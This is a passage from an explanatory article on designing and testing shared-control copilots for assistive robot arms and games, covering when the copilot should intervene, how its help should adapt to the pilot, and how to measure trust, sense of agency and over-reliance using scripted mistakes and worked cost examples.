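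The increases were significant only in the group whose software could switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest that these people got to know the robot better because it took a more active part. But the other group's ratings rose by nearly as much, and with ten people in each group, the study can't show that the software's initiative made the difference.

In the group whose software could switch control, people who said they understood it better switched control less often themselves and finished sooner. Nobody checked whether they could predict the next switch, so the ratings reflect only their impressions. Still, the results suggest that a copilot can seem easier to understand after an hour than after five minutes, even if its behaviour stays the same. Everyone in this group had at least 20 minutes of training that explained how the switching worked.

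### Dividing the controls and stating the rules

Giving the human and the copilot separate controls makes it clear who does what, but not what the copilot will do with its share. Hanabi players take turns, so they knew which moves were Other-Play's, but the agent still baffled them.

Splitting the actions between pilot and copilot helps more when the pilot keeps the one that is hardest to undo. In the missile game, a badly aimed crosshair did no harm until the player fired. The clinicians who let an AI agent rotate a guidewire while they controlled its forward movement had the same protection. With a robot arm, the copilot could likewise position the gripper and leave the pilot to close it.

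When the pilot and copilot must both move the same thing, the designer can give the copilot rules for stepping in and explain them to the pilot. In a study by Ahmetovic and colleagues, players and experts proposed such rules for games. A rule makes the copilot predictable only if the pilot can tell when it applies. For example, if the rule is "the copilot lines up the gripper within 10 centimetres of an object", the pilot can judge by eye when to expect help. The rule "the copilot takes over when it is 80% confident" is precise, but the pilot needs a display of the copilot's confidence to tell when it applies.

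Blending has a similar problem when the weight on the copilot's command changes. In Liu and colleagues' legible copilot, the weight varied between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the copilot's confidence and the distance to the goal. If the pilot pushes sideways at full speed while the copilot commands no sideways movement, the arm moves sideways at 60% of full speed when the weight is 0.4, but at only 20% when it is 0.8. The same push can therefore have three times as much effect at one moment as at another, and the pilot can only partly see why. A fixed weight would give less help near the goal, but the pilot could learn what a push does. A compromise is to change the weight only at a boundary the pilot can see, such as the same 10 centimetres.

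### Stepping in only when it clearly helps

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* turns this principle into a calculation. For every possible goal g, the software estimates Q(a | g), which is how well things will turn out after action a if g is what the pilot wants. It then compares the copilot's action a_c with the pilot's action a_p across all N goals:

A = (1/N) Σ sign[Q(a_c | g) − Q(a_p | g)]

Each goal contributes +1 if the copilot's action is better for it and −1 if the pilot's is. The copilot's action replaces the pilot's only when A = 1, meaning the copilot's action is better for every goal.

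Suppose the pilot pushes towards the cup and the copilot proposes moving towards the bottle. The proposal is better if the pilot wants the bottle (+1) and worse if the pilot wants the cup (−1), so A is 0 and the pilot's command goes through unchanged. If the pilot's push would knock over a glass, a detour is better whichever object the pilot wants, so A is 1 and the copilot steers round the glass.

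Eight people tested the rule in a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. They flew it without a copilot, with a diffusion copilot that adjusted every command, and with the same copilot acting only when the rule allowed. Nobody told them which version they were using.

| Outcome | Alone | Constant help | Selective help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14% | 68% | 92% |
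| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14% | 0% |
| Ran out of time | 0% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 86% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

Selective help produced far more good landings, and people felt that their inputs mattered about as much as when they flew alone. It also produced more than twice as many crashes as constant help. Some of that difference is misleading, because a spacecraft that hovers until time runs out doesn't crash. But where a crash could injure someone, as with a wheelchair, the designer would have to consider the crash rate first.

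The rule is easy to explain, but the study didn't ask pilots whether they could predict when the copilot would step in. The software decides again at every time step whether to intervene, so an intervention may be too brief to notice. A short vibration whenever the copilot takes over would help pilots connect the rule with what they feel.

The rule also limits what the copilot can do. It can keep the arm away from the glass, but it can't help the pilot reach the cup rather than the bottle, because any movement that favours the cup is worse for the bottle. A pilot whose hand shakes too much to aim at one of two close objects needs a copilot that infers the goal, with all the communication that requires.

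### Matching the pilot's skill

A copilot that steps in only when an action is bad for every goal gives different pilots different amounts of help without any adjustment. A skilled pilot rarely takes such actions, so the copilot rarely steps in. In tests with simulated pilots, an expert landed every time with selective help, but only 93% of the time with constant help. A pilot that sometimes acted at random landed 21% of the time alone and 83% of the time with selective help.

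A person's skill also affects which of the copilot's actions they can follow. Nexto's jump to turn the car round baffled a beginner, while Other-Play's moves bothered experienced players most. A designer might therefore choose tactics that the pilot already knows, even if the copilot could do better with different ones. A beginner's copilot could brake and turn on the ground, which is slower than an aerial turn but lets the player steer at the right moment. How much performance is worth giving up will depend on the task, and the designer can find out by comparing whole teams' scores rather than the copilot's alone.

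### A copilot that adapts or one that stays the same

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory of joint activity in which good teams need interpredictability, meaning that each partner can accurately anticipate what the other will do. A copilot that learns the pilot's habits gets better at anticipating the pilot, but its own behaviour changes as it learns, so the pilot may find the copilot harder to anticipate.

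Recent evidence supports adapting. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built a software partner for a cooperative game in which the players often can't see each other. It estimates where the other player is, what they will do in the next few moments and how they tend to behave over a longer period. Of 66 people who played with it and with other software partners, 48 ranked it first, and it also got the highest scores. People may have liked it partly because they scored well. The player and the software also controlled separate characters, so a surprising move by the software didn't drag the player along, as it would with a shared arm.

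Pilots with disabilities may need adaptation more than these players did. Someone whose hands tire during the day might need more help by evening than the morning's setting provides. In the *Rocket League* study, P3 wanted the copilot to learn her usual errors and correct for them.

Pilots adapt too, which is a reason to keep the copilot's behavior the same. A pilot using the arm that stops 2 cm too far to the right may have learned to aim 2 cm to the left. If an update removes the offset, the pilot's next reach will end 2 cm too far to the left. The arm has become more accurate, but the pair will do worse until the pilot unlearns the correction.

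A copilot that learns continuously can cause this problem again and again. In a simple model, after each reach the pilot corrects a share p of the error and the copilot corrects a share q:

next error = (1 − p − q) × current error

If only the pilot adapts and corrects the whole error (p = 1, q = 0), the error is gone after one reach. If both partners correct the whole error (p = q = 1), an error of 2 cm to the right becomes 2 cm to the left, then 2 cm to the right again, and keeps alternating without shrinking. With a slower copilot (p = 1, q = 0.1), the error shrinks to 0.2 cm on the next reach and 0.02 cm on the one after. Real pilots are less exact, but based on this model, a copilot should probably learn much more slowly than its pilot, or only between sessions.

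A copilot can respond to its pilot without changing its rules, so responsiveness and predictability conflict less than they first appear to. Yang and colleagues trained their software before anyone played with it. During the game, the software updated its estimates of the player but not how it acted on them. The selective copilot also helped weak pilots more than strong ones under a single fixed rule. An arm that infers a new goal on every reach can still be predictable, as long as the same push in the same situation leads to the same inference a week later.

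Some changes to the rules will still be necessary, for instance when a pilot's condition gets worse. The pilot should know about the change beforehand, be able to try it out, and be able to go back. P10's idea of a button that steps through several styles of support would help, because the copilot changes only when the player asks it to. None of these studies compared a fixed copilot with a learning one on the same shared-control task over weeks of use, as a wheelchair user would experience them. Until then, an update that makes an arm more accurate should come with a few practice reaches, away from anything that could spill.

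## Testing whether the communication works

A display can make people trust a copilot more without improving the team's results. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play a cooking game in which the player and the software each control a cook in the same kitchen. Half of the players could see what the software intended to do. They trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team, but over 50 short games they scored no higher than the others. A questionnaire alone would have made the display look like a clear success, and the score alone would not have shown that these players pressed fewer keys while performing about as many useful actions.

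### Setting up the comparison

A test of a copilot's communication needs these steps, in this order:

1. Fix the controller. Every version should use the same inference, blending and speed. Otherwise nobody can separate the effect of the display from the other changes, which was a problem in Hoegerman and colleagues' comparison. The arm's movements will still differ between versions, because people steer differently when they can see a display. Its response to a given push should not.
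2. Include a silent copilot, which gives the same help without any cues. Manual control is a useful extra condition, but comparing a display with manual control mixes the benefit of the display with the benefit of the assistance.
3. Vary one feature of the communication at a time, such as its channel, content or timing. A decoy can be revealing too, for example a box that always surrounds the object nearest the gripper. If people trust the decoy as much as the real display, their trust doesn't come from the information.
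4. Let people practise with every version, then vary the order in which they use them. Belsare and colleagues did both. They also told participants which version they were using, which is hard to avoid when a display is visible and is one reason to give behaviour more weight than ratings.
5. Script some mistakes, so that the copilot is confidently wrong at moments the tester has chosen.
6. Before collecting data, decide how bad a missed mistake is compared with an unnecessary intervention.

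Most published studies leave out the fifth step, an omission *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges. Waiting for natural mistakes isn't enough, because a display changes how people steer and therefore which mistakes the copilot makes. To script a wrong goal, the tester can start a trial with the copilot assigning 95% probability to the bottle when the pilot's task is to fetch the cup. The copilot then updates that probability by its usual rules, so the pilot can still change it by steering toward the cup.

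A second kind of mistake is harder to spot. The copilot correctly infers that the pilot wants the cup, but the camera places it three centimetres too far left. The pilot sees a box labelled "cup" and is reassured, even though the arm is on course to knock the cup over. A test that includes only wrongly inferred goals will make a goal display look safer than it is.

Participants also need a reason to rely on the copilot before it fails. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues arranged this with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In similar trials with a robot arm, the tester should use soft or empty objects, warn participants that the copilot can make mistakes, and explain afterwards that its behaviour was scripted.

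Testing a copilot with a handful of scripted mistakes won't establish that it is safe. Even if pilots catch all 20 mistakes in a test, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the inferred goal | Pause at an unexpected moment and ask which object the copilot is going for, allowing "can't tell" | Whether the pilot would have noticed without the question |
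| "Who did that?" | Replay short clips after a trial and check the answers against the log | Why the partner acted |
| Input effort | Average the size of the pilot's pushes | Whether the pilot eased off because of understanding, boredom or resignation |
| Time to correct a wrong inference | Time the first opposing push, then the switch to the right goal | Mistakes that the pilot never corrects |
| Workload | Combine a rating with a second task, such as responding to a signal | Whether the load is low because the pilot has given up |
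| Trust | Ask after each trial | Whether the copilot deserves the trust |
| Sense of agency | Ask how far the pilot felt in control | Whether the pilot was in control |

Asking people mid-task which target the copilot is heading for gave striking results for legible motion, but people who always name their own target will answer correctly whenever the copilot has identified that target. If the copilot is right in 80 of 100 trials, they score 80% overall but zero on the 20 trials where it is wrong, so the tester has to report the two groups of trials separately. With a real robot arm, the tester has to wait for a planned stop to ask the question, or ask it in a simulation instead.

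The question "Who did that?" has a clear answer when one partner controls each action, but often not when both partners' commands are blended, because both contributed to the movement. In that case, the tester can ask who had more influence over a particular turn and compare the answer with the two commands in the log.

Lower effort from the pilot is a good sign when the copilot is right, but it may be a bad sign when the copilot is wrong. A pilot who pushes less while the arm moves toward the wrong object is probably not paying attention, or no longer expects pushing to work. Averaging effort over all trials would count the drop as an improvement in either case.

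Correction time can mislead in a similar way. Suppose pilots with one display correct all ten scripted mistakes, in an average of two seconds. With another display, they correct only four, in an average of 1.2 seconds. The second display looks better on correction time, even though pilots left six mistakes uncorrected. A more reliable measure is the share of mistakes that pilots correct before the arm touches anything.

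It also helps to measure how soon the pilot notices the copilot's mistake separately from how long recovery takes. The pilot's first opposing push shows when they noticed. How soon the copilot then changes its inference depends partly on the direction of the push, since a push to one side can give it more information than a push straight at the object. A good display may therefore shorten recovery by helping pilots push in a more informative direction, even if they notice the mistake no sooner.

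Trust ratings predict behaviour. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made a decision, saw an AI's answer and could then change their minds. When the two disagreed, the correlation between a person's trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. But people with very high or very low trust relied on the AI inappropriately more often. A high rating therefore suggests that someone will rely on the copilot, but testers still need to check whether that reliance is appropriate.

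### Whether the pilot feels in control

Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It matters in shared control because a pilot may reject an arm that performs well but doesn't feel under their control.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how assistance affects this feeling. In the study, 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm to a small can. The weight on the robot's command was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants didn't know which. After trying each weight, they rated four statements, including whether the arm had moved as if obeying their will and whether they had caused its movement.

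As the robot's control weight rose, agency ratings fell on all four statements and the arm's path became shorter. Longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (0.52). Some reaches combined a nearly direct path with an agency rating above neutral, so a designer doesn't always have to choose between the two.

The copilot in this study already knew the goal, and the robot moved only while the person was pushing the joystick. People felt less in control even though the copilot was going to the right object, so drawing a box around that object might do little to restore their sense of control. The study didn't test this, because it didn't vary what the copilot communicated.

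In a second task, participants could set the robot's weight themselves with a dial. In about 54% of the 192 reaches, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started. In two-thirds of the reaches, participants didn't touch the dial after setting off. Some participants may have wanted an even split, but others probably left the dial alone, as Collier and colleagues recognise. A tester who offers a similar control should vary its starting position.

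They also propose measuring the angle between the pilot's command and the command the arm carries out, which a computer can calculate during the reach. If the pilot pushes straight ahead and the arm moves (0.6, 0.4), as in the first example of the cup and the bottle, the angle is about 56 degrees. Larger average angles went with lower agency. The angle is useful for finding moments when the pilot may feel overruled. It is less useful for comparing displays, since it is the same with or without an explanation if the pilot pushes in the same way.

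Announcing the next action seems to help. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which people supervised an automated aircraft system. Messages about the system's next action improved performance and people's acceptance of the system. A later review by Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that the messages increased the sense of control. However, these people were supervising, and a pilot who is also flying has less attention for messages.

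### Measuring agency without asking about it

People who have just cooperated with a machine may give the answer they think the researcher wants. An indirect measure avoids this by using the fact that the delay between an action and its effect tends to seem shorter to people when they cause the effect themselves.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied this to a flight simulator. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants chose a new heading to avoid another aircraft, pressed a button to carry it out, and then estimated how long the confirmation took to appear. The more of the procedure the researchers automated, the longer the delay seemed.

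*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) used the same measure to test a display of the software's confidence. Participants had to steer away from a cloud of moving dots. In some trials they chose the direction, and in others the software imposed its choice. Their sense of agency was higher when the software displayed its confidence, and it varied with the software's reliability only when they could see that confidence. The measure is noisy, and the researchers had to exclude six of the 40 participants because their estimates bore little relation to the real delays. The measure also needs a distinct action followed by a distinct effect. Continuous steering has neither, so a tester would have to add something like a tone shortly after the pilot presses a button to close the gripper.

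Neither agency ratings nor time estimates show how much control a person has. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which players felt more in control when the computer ignored their incorrect commands than when it carried out every command. In a similar experiment, the effect persisted even when people knew that the assistance had improved their performance. This feeling is pleasant for the player, but it resembles the mistake of the beginners who thought they had made the *Spelunky* explorer jump. Agency ratings are therefore best collected alongside answers to the question "Who did that?"

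### A display that helps on average and still does harm

Suppose a pilot uses an arm to fetch a cup 100 times. The arm is right in 80 trials. In the other 20, it identifies the right cup but misjudges its position, and will knock the cup over. In each trial, the pilot either lets the arm proceed or intervenes. One version of the copilot is silent, and the other puts a box around the cup.

| Outcome | Silent | With the display |
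|---|---|---|
| Arm right, pilot lets it proceed | 50 | 76 |
| Arm right, pilot intervenes needlessly | 30 | 4 |
| Arm wrong, pilot intervenes | 16 | 6 |
| Arm wrong, pilot lets it proceed | 4 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 82 |

The display raises the number of correct decisions from 66 to 82, which most studies would report as a success. But the pilot now catches only 6 of the 20 errors instead of 16.

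Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the errors cost. Count each needless intervention as 1 and each missed error as c. The total cost is 30 + 4c with the silent copilot and 4 + 14c with the display. The two are equal when

c = (30 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 2.6

so the display is a net loss once a missed error costs more than 2.6 times as much as a needless intervention. If the cup is empty and plastic, c might be 2, and the display wins by 32 to 38. If the cup holds hot tea and c is 10, the display loses by 144 to 70.

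The example also shows the difference between raising trust and calibrating it. With the display, the pilot lets the arm proceed more often when it is right (95% of the time instead of 62.5%), but also when it is wrong (70% instead of 20%). Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures how well someone tells the two cases apart:

d′ = z(share let through when right) − z(share let through when wrong)

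Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. The d′ is 1.16 for the silent copilot and 1.12 with the display. The display has made the pilot more willing to let the arm carry on, but no better at recognising errors. If it had raised calibrated trust, the pilot might have let through 76 of the right trials and still only 4 of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 2.5.

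The break-even point depends on the copilot's error rate. If the pilot's behaviour stayed the same but the arm were wrong in only 5 of 100 trials, the display would be worth having as long as a missed error was less than about 12 times as bad as a needless intervention. But people may watch less carefully when errors are rare, so a test with many scripted mistakes can make pilots look more vigilant than they will be at home.

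### Recent experiments with wrong advice

Experiments on written advice have found similar patterns. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including the incorrect ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself.

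*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar contrast in fact-checking, where some forms of assistance helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, with no overall gain. Showing only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on the cases the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on the cases it had misjudged. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one kind of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, people did not improve significantly and adopted its incorrect answers more than half the time.

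More openness does not guarantee better judgement. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked people what they would do when a healthcare robot in the home contradicted a person's memory. They tended to trust the robot, whether it explained a little or a lot. *Engaging with AI* (2025), however, found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow good suggestions and resist bad ones, while explanations in text or pictures made no significant difference.

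None of these people were steering anything, and they often didn't know the right answer. A pilot who wants the cup knows at once that "bottle" is wrong, so over-reliance on a wrong goal should be less common in shared control than these results suggest, provided the pilot looks at the display. The results apply more directly to things the pilot can't easily check, such as whether the camera has located the cup correctly.

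They also suggest a remedy. Evidence and sources helped because people could use them to check the AI. For the arm, the equivalent would be to mark the exact point where the gripper will close. If the camera has the cup's position wrong, the mark will appear beside the cup.

Designers should also look for too little reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be the more common problem, although this varied with context. The 30 needless interventions in the invented example are cases of under-reliance, and they are a burden for someone who finds every push tiring.

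### Who takes part, and for how long

People who need assistive arms rarely take part in tests of them. Belsare and colleagues' campus participants had an average age of 28. Collier and colleagues report that about 83% of their participants were 30 or younger, and warn that their findings don't carry over directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

Tests with students may not show how well the communication works for disabled pilots. Collier and colleagues cite a study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks, with either manual control or full autonomy. Autonomy took significantly less effort, but the average satisfaction score at the end was higher for manual control. A student who tries the arm for an hour might well choose the easier option. Disabled pilots' switches, seating and fatigue can also determine whether they can notice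 a cue or make a correction.

Expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't remove it. When the suggestion was wrong in the mammogram study, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI's bare suggestion was wrong, tutors answered 66% of questions incorrectly, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. In shared control, the relevant expert may be someone who has steered the same arm every day for years, and we can learn little about what that person needs to hear by testing first-time users.

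Another limit is the length of the studies. Belsare and colleagues' study took about 75 minutes per person, including practice, and they call for longer ones. Over several months, a pilot may learn the copilot's habits and need fewer cues, but may also stop watching what it does. *Who Should I Believe?* warns that growing used to a robot at home could make people trust it too much, but it didn't follow anyone long enough to find out. Repeating the same test on the first day, after a week and after three months would show which effect is stronger.

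Mistakes in a laboratory also have little consequence for participants. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found a steep drop in performance when an AI gave wrong advice on matching faces, and notes that people may agree with the AI more readily when errors have no consequences. A pilot who is using the system to eat dinner has more reason to pay attention than a study participant does.

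### Checklist for a finished copilot

1. Give it to a new user with only its normal instructions. After ten minutes, can they say which actions are theirs and which are the copilot's?
2. Ask which goal it has inferred at several unexpected moments, including some when it is wrong. Do the answers match the log in both cases?
3. Make it reach for the wrong object, then for the right object in the wrong place. Does the pilot stop it before it touches anything?
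4. Try to overrule it when it is fully confident. Does a firm push or a stop button work every time, and what happens if the pilot simply lets go?
5. Switch off the communication and leave the assistance on. If nothing gets worse, the cues may not be worth the attention they take.
6. Ask the developer for results split by whether the copilot was right or wrong. An average over both can hide missed errors.
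7. Work out how costly a missed error would have to be before the silent version became the better choice. Let the people who would suffer the errors say whether theirs cost more than that.
8. Check who took part in the tests. Did they include people with the same impairments, input devices and experience as the intended users?
9. Test the same pilots again after several weeks, with their consent to a few scripted mistakes. Do they still catch as many?
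10. Look at what pilots do with the settings at home. If most of them have turned a cue off, find out why before turning it back on.
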